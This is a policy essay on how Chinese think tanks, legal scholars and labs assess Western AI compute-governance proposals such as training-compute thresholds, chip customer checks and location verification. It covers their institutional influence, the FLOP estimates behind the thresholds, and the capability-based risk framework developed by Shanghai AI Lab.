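# How Chinese think tanks and academics read Western proposals to govern AI compute

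## Western compute proposals and the Chinese institutions that assess them

Compute governance means monitoring or regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. In recent years, governments and researchers in the United States and Europe have proposed that developers report very large training runs, that cloud companies identify who rents their chips, and that exporters confirm where the chips they sold have ended up.

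China has more at stake in these proposals than any other country except the United States. Its developers train models that compete with American ones, and they want chips that American companies design. Chinese scholars have therefore had reason to ask whether the proposals are a way to hold China back, a way to reduce a real danger, or something that China might join on conditions. The answers took on more practical importance in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the agreement left open what the two sides would discuss and who would represent China.

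### Why regulators look at chips

Chips are easier to regulate than software because they are physical objects, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it, and a new algorithm can spread through a paper or an engineer who knows it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for regulating chips on four properties. First, outsiders can detect large-scale training, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Second, sellers can refuse to supply chips. Third, officials can count chips and measure the work they do. Fourth, a handful of firms dominate key steps in the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography used to print the finest circuits, so a rule that binds those firms reaches nearly everyone.

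These properties give a government what the paper calls "visibility", the ability to follow who is developing advanced AI, and "allocation", a say in who builds which systems and when. A reader in Beijing will notice that both concern who develops AI.

Proposals to govern compute depend on a link between training compute and what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, reviews the evidence for that link. As developers add training compute, along with data and model size, a model's error rate falls fairly smoothly. Its ability to do real tasks also rises, though with occasional jumps that nobody predicted. A regulator can estimate the compute before training starts and check the figure afterwards. A frontier training run costs millions of dollars, so a rule aimed at such runs does not affect universities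 and small companies.

Algorithmic progress is the weak point of controls on chips. The article cites an estimate that better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could then reach today's results with a sixteenth of today's compute. Chip controls therefore become less effective each year unless regulators keep adjusting them, and a developer short of chips has a strong reason to work on efficiency.

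### The three proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report to the government or meet other requirements, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first one, which ended when President Trump revoked the order. The European Union set its own in the AI Act of 2024.

A customer check requires a chip seller or cloud provider to identify its customers. Banks have long done this under the name "know your customer", or KYC. For AI, the check matters most in the cloud, where a customer can use thousands of chips without owning any.

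Location verification means confirming where an exported chip is. An inspector could visit the data centre, or the chip could respond to a signal, revealing its approximate distance from the sender. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, proposes such verification.

### Denying chips and attaching duties

Export controls are legal limits on selling listed goods, in this case advanced AI chips, to certain countries or users. They deny access because of who the buyer is or what the buyer might do. A safety measure lets the buyer have the chip but attaches duties to its use, such as reporting training runs, testing models and admitting inspectors. The same tool can be used both to deny access and to enforce these duties, although the two purposes are easy to distinguish in principle.

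Location verification is the clearest case of a mechanism that could serve either export controls or an international agreement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has designed a way to locate chips that are already on the market. Its *Compute Policy* page presents this as a help in enforcing export controls, next to a report on AI chips smuggled into China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would use the same knowledge to check for hidden data centres if several governments agreed to refrain from some dangerous kind of AI development. It proposes accounting for nearly all AI chips, then verifying that they are being used for something else. That scheme would fail unless it covered American chips as thoroughly as Chinese ones, whereas export enforcement needs to cover only the chips that leave the United States.

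The other two tools can also serve both safety and export control. A customer check might identify someone renting chips to design a pathogen, or a Chinese company renting chips abroad that it cannot buy at home. A compute threshold might trigger a safety test or the refusal of a licence.

Some proposals deliberately combine the two purposes. In a survey of Western think tanks published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University, Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi highlight Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's suggestion that the United States rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. Chinese customers would get the computing power, but the American side could withdraw it at any time. Ordinary export policy does something similar. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a new licensing policy for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip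 and similar products, and IAPS published a memo on it. Under a licensing policy, the same office can attach conditions to a sale or refuse it.

From the beginning, the case for compute governance has included the power to exclude buyers, so a Chinese analyst can suspect that a safety proposal also serves as an export control without assuming bad faith.

### Six institutions and their routes to policymakers

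Six institutions appear repeatedly below. They do research and testing, give advice and talk with foreigners, but none of them issues China's AI regulations. That is mainly the job of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with several ministries as co-signatories. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the closest of these institutions to rule-making. According to Sheehan, the ministry co-signs the regulator's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them through CAICT and other subordinate bodies. CAICT has evaluated AI products as a third party since 2018, publishes reports on the governance of large models, and leads an industry alliance. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*,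 think the alliance probably gives it a high degree of influence over companies. A CAICT opinion on how to measure a model may need few further steps to become a standard.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is under the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that publishes translations of Chinese policy writing. CSIS also credits CICIR with significant influence on how leaders think about foreign policy. The fullest public description is *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), compiled by the Open Source Center, a US government office. At that time CICIR had 380 staff. It did research commissioned by the government, sent results to "relevant government departments" and published journals open to any subscriber. Over an eighteen-month period, 53 percent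 of the foreign affairs articles in its main Chinese-language journal were about the United States. The profile's more colourful claims about intelligence work deserve little weight, because they rest partly on a Hong Kong magazine that the profile describes as prone to sensationalism. CICIR's most important scholar on AI is Li Yan, the director of its institute for technology and cyber security.

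Tsinghua University in Beijing houses two of the six institutions. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which opened in 2018, works on security and foreign policy, and its aims include offering policy suggestions to decision-makers. Since October 2019 it has held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The head of CISS, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) produces policy research and runs an annual international forum. Its link to government, through its head, Xue Lan, is better documented than that of CISS. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and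 as chair of the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Xue also addresses a wider public, for example in an interview at the 2026 World AI Conference that the China newsletter Pekingnology published in English.

The two Tsinghua institutes share many staff, and Fu is honorary chair of I-AIIG, so if both endorse an idea, that is closer to one independent endorsement than to two.

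Zhang (2025), in *Navigating the In-Between Space*, compares CAICT with CISS and finds that both act as brokers, carrying ideas between government, companies and universities, and in some cases between China and other countries. Their different ties to the state give them somewhat different kinds of influence.

The remaining two institutions are in Shanghai. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that mainly works to advance AI technology and support the AI industry. It publishes papers and test suites, including SALAD-Bench, which covers requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has voiced concern about humans losing control of AI. The laboratory's channels to officials are harder to trace than CAICT's. One is its place in the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China in dealings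 with foreign AI safety institutes.

Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is supported by the Shanghai municipal government, its most visible official tie. The center holds forums, lists policy advice among its tasks, and launched a twice-yearly series of papers in June 2026. The first issue includes work by Li Yan of CICIR and Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so a paper in the series is poor evidence of what Fudan's own researchers think.

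### How far to trust the texts

China has more than 1,900 think tanks. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, sorts them by their distance from the party and the government. By its definitions, CAICT and CICIR are "official" because they are units of state bodies, while the Tsinghua and Fudan centres are "semi-official" because they answer to a university and have more discretion over what they study. That discretion is limited because the university has its own party committee. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), a brief from the National University of Singapore, applies the Chinese term "white glove" to foreign-policy bodies that look independent but act as fronts for the party-state. It also observes that closeness to the party-state often makes an institution more prominent in domestic policymaking and better known abroad.

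Foreign readers have the most reason to read the institutions that officials listen to, but those institutions are probably also the least free to publish dissenting views.

The frankest material is not public. Leaders write comments, known as *pishi*, on the reports they receive, and can also use them to request research. Think tanks compete for this attention. MERICS reports that a good deal of open and critical discussion may take place inside official think tanks, but only for an internal audience. Outsiders cannot know what CICIR has told ministers about American plans to track chips, and an institution that has published nothing on a proposal may still have studied it closely.

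The intended audience shapes what outsiders can read. In February 2025 Fu Ying published an English opinion piece for foreign readers in the *South China Morning Post*, under a headline calling for cooperation on AI safety to transcend geopolitical interference. The piece is good evidence of what Fu wanted foreigners to hear, but weaker evidence of what Fu would recommend in Beijing. Chinese think tanks face pressure to repeat official talking points to foreigners, even in unofficial dialogues, and MERICS notes that members of the think tank community have voiced discontent about this.

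Colleagues and officials are the main readers of articles in Chinese academic journals. The authors also work under political limits, but they have less reason to reassure Washington and often end with recommendations to their own government. The Fudan series falls in between. It accepts manuscripts in both languages and is meant to reach foreign readers, yet Lang and Zhang close their survey with advice for China.

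A sensible way to weigh these statements is by how much their authors risked in making them. A scholar who acknowledges in a Chinese journal that an American safety proposal has merit tells the reader more than one who repeats the foreign ministry's position in an English newspaper.

No author discussed here speaks for the Chinese state. Sheehan also cautions that the people best placed to engage with Americans often hold little power in the system, while those with power often lack both the experience and the inclination. There is still reason to take the texts seriously rather than dismiss them as scripted. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China. They also trace how a small group of academics, some of whom have publicly warned about human extinction, worked for years to create a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and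 succeeded.

### Three readings and four questions

The containment reading of a proposal is that its main purpose or effect is to hold back China's AI development. An analyst can read a proposal this way because of its effect, even while believing that its supporters are sincere. The safety reading is that the proposal addresses a real danger from AI, so the debate should be about how well it would work. The conditional reading is that China could accept the proposal if it bound both sides, if both sides had designed it, or if it were separate from export controls.

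One person can hold several readings of these proposals. In one article, Li Yan warns that governments that define national security too broadly end up splitting supply chains and standards into rival camps. The same article calls for binding red lines. If a model offers a credible path to mass casualties or the paralysis of critical infrastructure, Li wants research and deployment to stop immediately and third-party verification to begin. Li defines these lines by the harm a model could do rather than by the compute used to build it.

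Lang and Zhang are also hard to classify. They sorted 911 publications by seven Western think tanks, dating from January 2023 to April 2026. Great-power competition and military questions account for 47 percent of the publications, and international cooperation and global governance for about 10 percent. Lang and Zhang expect tighter and more precise controls on advanced chips and cloud computing. They also expect some room for cooperation on verifying models and on catastrophic risk, because both countries have a practical need to avoid losing control. Six of the seven think tanks are large American institutions and the seventh is Belgian. The sample omits IAPS, which has a design for locating chips. The figures therefore describe the policy mainstream in Washington better than they describe the specialists who work on compute.

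Motives are hard to prove in either direction. The design of a measure is easier to inspect, and four questions about it bring most of the disagreement into the open:

1. Whom does it cover? A reporting duty for every developer above a certain size binds American companies along with everyone else. A duty to track exported chips binds only buyers abroad.
2. Who holds the data or the keys? If a chip reports its position to an American manufacturer, the American government may be able to obtain the record. A key for remote disablement, which switches a chip off or limits it from a distance, is a much larger power than knowing where the chip is.
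3. Who wrote the standard? Li counts among the failings of global AI governance that its rules favour the interests of a few actors. A sound technical standard can still meet resistance in Beijing if Chinese engineers first saw it when it was finished.
4. What follows from a breach? It could be a fine, a safety test, a round of consultations or the end of chip supplies. A country that depends on another's chips will look at the last of these first, and if supplies can stop, even a mild reporting duty starts to look like leverage.

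## Reporting thresholds based on training compute

*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) treats passing a compute threshold as a reason for a government to examine a model more closely, not as proof that the model is dangerous.

Heim prefers compute to other possible triggers for practical reasons. Developers know the figure in advance, so they can protect their systems against theft before training starts. They also gain little by evading the threshold, because cutting training compute generally makes a model weaker, whereas a developer could tune a model to score badly on a benchmark without making it less capable. Cloud providers can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model or its data.

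### Estimating training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. (The similar term FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) Researchers usually estimate a training run with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) that are active for each token, or word fragment. D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

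A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. Training it would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, FLOP. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the 2023 US executive order.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024, took much less compute to train. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as mixture of experts. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. A post on the mailing list of Nexa (2025), an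 internet research centre in Turin, used the correct figure to argue that DeepSeek had dealt the AI Act a heavy blow.

Outsiders can do this calculation only when a developer publishes both numbers, as DeepSeek did. Heim observes that researchers used to publish their training compute but now often keep it private, probably for competitive reasons, so the figures for models such as GPT-4 are estimates. A Chinese company that publishes its technical details may therefore be easier to check than an American one that does not. The formula leaves out some compute, such as abandoned runs and reinforcement learning after the main training.

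DeepSeek-V3 is now two years old. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of about four to five a year over the past decade. A Chinese developer that had kept to that pace from DeepSeek-V3's level would have passed the EU line around the end of 2025 and would be training at roughly 5 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, between the two lines. This is a projection, and Chinese developers may well have grown more slowly because export controls limit the chips they can buy. Even so, a model with DeepSeek-V3's active parameters would cross the EU line with 45 trillion training tokens, about three times as many as DeepSeek used.

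### What the rules require and whom they bind

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to notify the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, and one appeared to have crossed the biological one. The order separately required companies to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

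By contrast, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) classifies a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Compute is a stand-in for particularly high capabilities, which are the source of systemic risk according to *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles.

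The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2025, these duties have applied to any company that offers such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* points out that the Act does not cover a Chinese company that trains a model and offers it only in China.

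In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can amend the threshold without reopening the Act, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim thinks hardware should not be on that list, because better chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper but, unlike better algorithms, do not change what a model can learn from them.

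A reporting threshold could instead rise with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule for every model within a factor of ten of that run, and forecasts that it would cover a stable number of models, with a median of 14 to 16. A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. If an American company had done the largest run, a moving threshold would exempt any Chinese company whose largest run used less than a tenth as much compute, while a fixed threshold would eventually cover that company too.

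In the United States, the 10²⁶ threshold survived in state law. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to work out a different approach, according to the analysis of *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main duties are to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. New York enacted a similar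 law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

Washington has since moved to a voluntary arrangement. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the federal government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order relies on assessments of a model's cyber capabilities instead of the training compute measure used in Biden's order.

### What Chinese scholars take from the EU and American rules

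Chinese legal scholars have written at length about the AI Act and Biden's order, but seven general web searches in Chinese found none who assesses the thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. This is only weak evidence of indifference, because the searches could have missed a paragraph on FLOP inside a long law-review article. There are also signs of interest. Heim wrote in 2024 that discussions in Chinese policy circles pointed to similar measures, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that a group of influential scholars in China has advocated compute thresholds. Chinese draft legislation also includes compute among its criteria.

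Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* ("AI Law", 2024), a symposium in a journal of Beihang University in Beijing, is the most useful text for seeing how Chinese lawyers use the Western rules. Its eight contributors discuss what a Chinese law on AI should contain.

Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, wants China to borrow the narrow scope of the EU and American rules. Cheng argues that China is catching up with the leader and that regulating all AI alike would slow it down. The EU reserves its main duties on general-purpose AI for models with systemic risk. The American order requires disclosure only for models more powerful than GPT-4 and leaves those already on the market largely alone. Cheng concludes that China, too, should define a limited class of high-risk systems and foundation models (large models on which others build products) and relax the rules for the rest.

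The American order set its reporting threshold as a number of computing operations, but Cheng describes it as a level of ability, "above GPT-4". For China, Cheng proposes criteria based on a system's use, technical capability and number of users. A compute figure could be used to measure technical capability, but Cheng does not suggest one.

In the same essay, Cheng lists weak supply chains and continued American suppression among the long-term problems of Chinese AI, and recommends public funding for basic technology and for key software and hardware. This criticism of the United States appears in a passage on industrial policy. Cheng cites the American reporting rule in a different passage, as an example of sensible restraint, and evidently did not see the duty to report large training runs as a form of suppression.

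The EU's AI Act applies to a foreign system if its output is used in the EU. Han Xuzhi, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, cites this clause in arguing that a Chinese law should cover activity abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. Yang Jianjun, of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, wants Chinese law to have similar reach to protect the country's sovereignty. Neither could easily object in principle when the EU applies its rules to a Chinese developer that sells in Europe.

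Han differs from the EU on two points that matter for thresholds. The first is what the law should regulate. Chinese writers often describe AI as a combination of algorithms, compute and data, and Han argues that an AI law should govern the development, supply and use of products and services rather than these components. That view is compatible with a threshold if compute only determines which developers have duties, but it is harder to reconcile with controls on the supply or ownership of chips.

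Han and Cheng would also regulate open-source AI more lightly than the EU does. Han would exempt anyone who supplies AI free and open source, arguing that such a supplier cannot control what others do with it and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. Cheng wants to exempt open-source models from legal liability. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not once a model falls into the systemic-risk class. Leading Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so the EU threshold is most likely to conflict with Chinese preferences over how to regulate open models. Meta could make the same complaint.

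Two other contributors to the symposium propose triggers that do not use FLOP. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, would put extra duties on foundation models that reach a certain level of capability and let the authorities adjust the categories as the technology changes. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, prefers a list of activities that need a licence, with a simpler registration duty for other services once they have enough users. Zhou worries that vaguely defined risk categories would leave companies unable to predict what the law requires. A numerical threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP is one way to address that worry, though Zhou does not discuss it.

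When compute does appear in the symposium, the authors mostly want more of it. Zhang Linghan calls for public computing platforms and a system for sharing capacity. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, both at Beihang, argue that an AI law should not only prevent risks but also guarantee innovators a supply of algorithms, compute and data. These Chinese lawyers are responding to a shortage of compute, whereas Western advocates of compute governance want to monitor a few companies that have enormous amounts of it. That difference may help explain why the lawyers are more interested in supplying compute than in using it to regulate AI.

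### A rival standard, or a technique to compare

Some scholars focus more on whose rules will spread. In *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗?* (2024), Su Kezhen and Shen Wei of Shanghai Jiao Tong University doubt that the AI Act will produce a "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world adopt EU rules to gain access to the European market. They argue that the EU trails the United States and China in AI, and that countries with stronger industries can compete with it as regulators. Su and Shen treat the Act as a rival standard rather than a plot against Chinese companies, and they want Chinese rules to fit the emerging global consensus and win China a strong position in the regulatory competition.

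In *人工智能立法* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications treat the EU law as a model with lessons for China. They recommend a clear safety baseline, partly to stop "over-securitisation", the habit of treating too many questions as matters of security, from harming innovation. Chinese writers often accuse Washington of over-securitisation, but Xu and Zhang are warning China's own legislators about it.

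Two broader comparisons assess the Western rules as techniques, focusing mainly on how each system balances innovation against risk and what China can learn from it. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025), Ling Bin and Ma Runyi of Peking University's law school compare the EU to a controlling parent and the United States to a night watchman. They find a third approach in China and Britain, which they call companion-style regulation. Sun and Yusufu's *全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), a study of AI legislation around the world by a team led by Sun Jin of Wuhan University, makes a similar comparison. It describes American rules as flexible and friendly to innovation, EU rules as strict and graded by risk, and differences between national standards as an obstacle to cooperation.

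Wang Zijian's undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (2025), traces the negotiations that produced the EU's tier for powerful models, from June 2022 to December 2023. EU legislators at first wanted strict duties for all general-purpose AI and held to that position despite heavy lobbying by large American companies. They gave way after smaller European firms, including Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, won over the French, German and Italian governments. The compromise put limited duties on a few high-impact models and left the rest largely to self-regulation. An undergraduate thesis carries less authority than a journal article, but this one draws on draft laws, company position papers and records of lobbying meetings. Wang argues that the EU confined its strictest duties to the largest models to spare European companies, and does not cite keeping Chinese companies out as a reason.

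Practising lawyers make a similar distinction between regulation and containment. *人工智能3.0* (2025), a volume from the large Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, places its chapters on EU and American AI regulation in a section on legislation. A chapter on European and American export controls, which has *weidu* (encirclement or containment) in its title, is in a separate section on trade and geopolitics.

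The claim that the threshold is a barrier to Chinese firms is not a main argument for any of these authors. But most of them wrote before any Chinese model had probably passed the EU threshold, when the rule was easier to discuss calmly because it placed no burden on Chinese companies. Their response when the Commission opens a case against a Chinese developer will show whether this objection becomes more prominent.

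### Fudan's reading of the American shift

The sharpest Chinese criticism concerns the arrangement that has replaced the federal threshold. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (Yao Xu et al., 2026) examines the order of 2 June and a national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later. Its six authors work in the research office of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which published the analysis on 24 June. They describe the revocation of Biden's order as the removal of constraints on the industry, but never mention compute thresholds.

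They think the United States still wants light regulation for business but also wants to know earlier what frontier models can do and to have more control over who uses them. They cite as an example Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws influenced the American debate in spring 2026. The order that followed was milder than its early drafts, which included longer and stricter reviews.

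The phrase "trusted partners" troubles Yao and colleagues. The order lets the government help choose who receives a new model early. They expect that access to frontier models will come to depend on a company's security record and its relations with Washington, as well as on its ability to pay. Companies and allies chosen as trusted partners would have to accept American technical standards, while open-source developers and countries in the Global South might be excluded.

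On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that its two most advanced models were subject to export controls covering every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic shut off access worldwide until 1 July. Yao and colleagues call the episode an escalation of securitisation.

Their analysis does not compare the new arrangement with the old threshold, but it contains enough information to do so. The numerical threshold left officials little to decide, since Biden's order required an American company to report any model trained above 10²⁶ operations, whoever its customers were. Under a scheme for trusted partners, somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a Chinese company can guess that it will not be included. The federal threshold was probably easier for Chinese observers to accept as a safety measure than the voluntary scheme that followed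 it.

### Do the thresholds contain China?

The containment reading fits poorly with which companies the thresholds cover. Biden's order placed duties on American companies but not on Chinese ones, so any cost or delay fell on China's competitors. The EU threshold applies to everyone who sells in Europe, and in its early years it favoured DeepSeek. A model the size of Meta's largest was above the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which competed with models of that class, was well below it.

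The penalties also look like those in ordinary regulation. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the EU market. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A Chinese developer could lose money or European customers under these rules, but not its supply of chips.

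The complaint about who set the thresholds is stronger. EU institutions settled on 10²⁵ in negotiations among European governments, legislators and companies, and American officials chose 10²⁶. Chinese institutions had no part in either decision, and the Commission can change the EU figure without consulting them. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold. If they had lowered it soon after a Chinese company did well with a model below it, the change would have looked in Beijing as if it were aimed at that company.

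Such a change could have been defended on technical grounds. Western critics, including van der Geest (2025) in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, had already cited DeepSeek as evidence that compute is a poor guide to a model's effects. *Beyond FLOPs*, by two lawyers at an American firm (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026), also criticises classifying models by FLOP. A Chinese scholar who rejected the metric would be agreeing with these Western critics, so doubts about it do not by themselves indicate a national grievance.

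The containment reading is most persuasive when a government or researcher ties the threshold to foreign access to AI. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that required a licence to export the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same number the US had already used to decide which American models warranted a safety check. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

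Some researchers would permanently link compute thresholds to chip access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so that governments can reassure one another that nobody is building excessively dangerous systems. It suggests that access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part, which in principle gives any country a way to get them. But the full title also calls for a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to develop frontier AI. A Chinese reader would see a scheme in which the United States and its allies supply the chips, set the conditions and build the most advanced systems together. Under such a scheme, a country that failed to report a training run could lose its supply of chips, so the threshold would give the suppliers leverage that existing thresholds do not.

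A reciprocal version would face a more basic problem, because nobody can yet check the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a developer has reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run. A developer might also stay under the threshold by splitting a run between reporting jurisdictions, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A domestic regulator can partly compensate with audits, whistleblowers and the threat of fines, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other's numbers.

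## Compute and capability in the work of CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab

A government that cannot check a developer's compute figures can still test the finished model. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have both built their safety work around such tests. They judge a model mainly by what it can do and give little weight to compute.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Version 1.0 came out in 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework is guidance for developers and has no legal force. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) restate its method in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and adapt it to models whose weights anyone can download. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

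The method divides a threat into three parts. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including the rules and oversight that apply there. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. Suppose someone with some laboratory training keeps failing to grow a dangerous pathogen. Many models can recite textbook biology, but a model that can work out why the experiment failed removes the real obstacle. Tse and colleagues call such an ability a bottleneck and want developers to give it particular attention.

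A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

Test results then determine the model's zone. A developer can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. Yellow-zone safeguards usually include identifying users, restricting what passes through the model's online interface, and overseeing where customers deploy it. Identifying users is a customer check on the people who use a model, whereas the Western proposals check those who buy or rent chips.

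As Tse and colleagues describe them, none of these steps depends on how much compute went into the model. They treat compute mostly as something an attacker needs. A skilled developer with a single server can fine-tune a model using public tools, but running and modifying the largest models takes far more compute. They therefore expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, although such a group could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model.

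They come closest to the Western argument on model size. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous abilities more in larger models, and they want developers to estimate that increase before training, when choosing how large a model to build. This treats size as an early sign of danger, which is also the main argument for a compute threshold.

### Adapting the lines to open models

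Most yellow-zone safeguards stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because users can run the model on their own machines and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower thresholds for open models, so that an ability a company could safely offer through its own servers might count as too dangerous to publish. They also want testers to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before measuring what it can do, because attackers will fine-tune it too.

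They base the amount of testing an open model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation before release and an outside audit. One at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below that level needs only simplified tests. This resembles a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run, but it measures capability instead of compute. It also places lighter requirements on Chinese developers as long as their open models trail the best American closed ones.

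The final judgement depends on a fourth factor, society's resilience. The same model could be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and mandatory screening of DNA orders, and unacceptable in one without them. This is sensible as risk analysis but hard to turn into law. Zhou Hui's worry about vague risk categories applies here, since a company could not know in advance whether its model would be judged acceptable.

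Tse and colleagues also discuss a form of hardware control in which a model's parameters are encrypted, the keys are managed on the chip, and the model runs only after authorised decryption. They find the idea promising in concept but note that nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier model. Evidently they have no objection in principle to putting a safeguard in a chip. But the lock they describe protects a particular model, and a chip that an American company could switch off remotely would raise different questions.

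### What the laboratory's tests found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine were American and one was French. The open models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The laboratory could not give sizes for the five closed American models, so it could not have estimated their training compute with the usual formula, but it could still test them.

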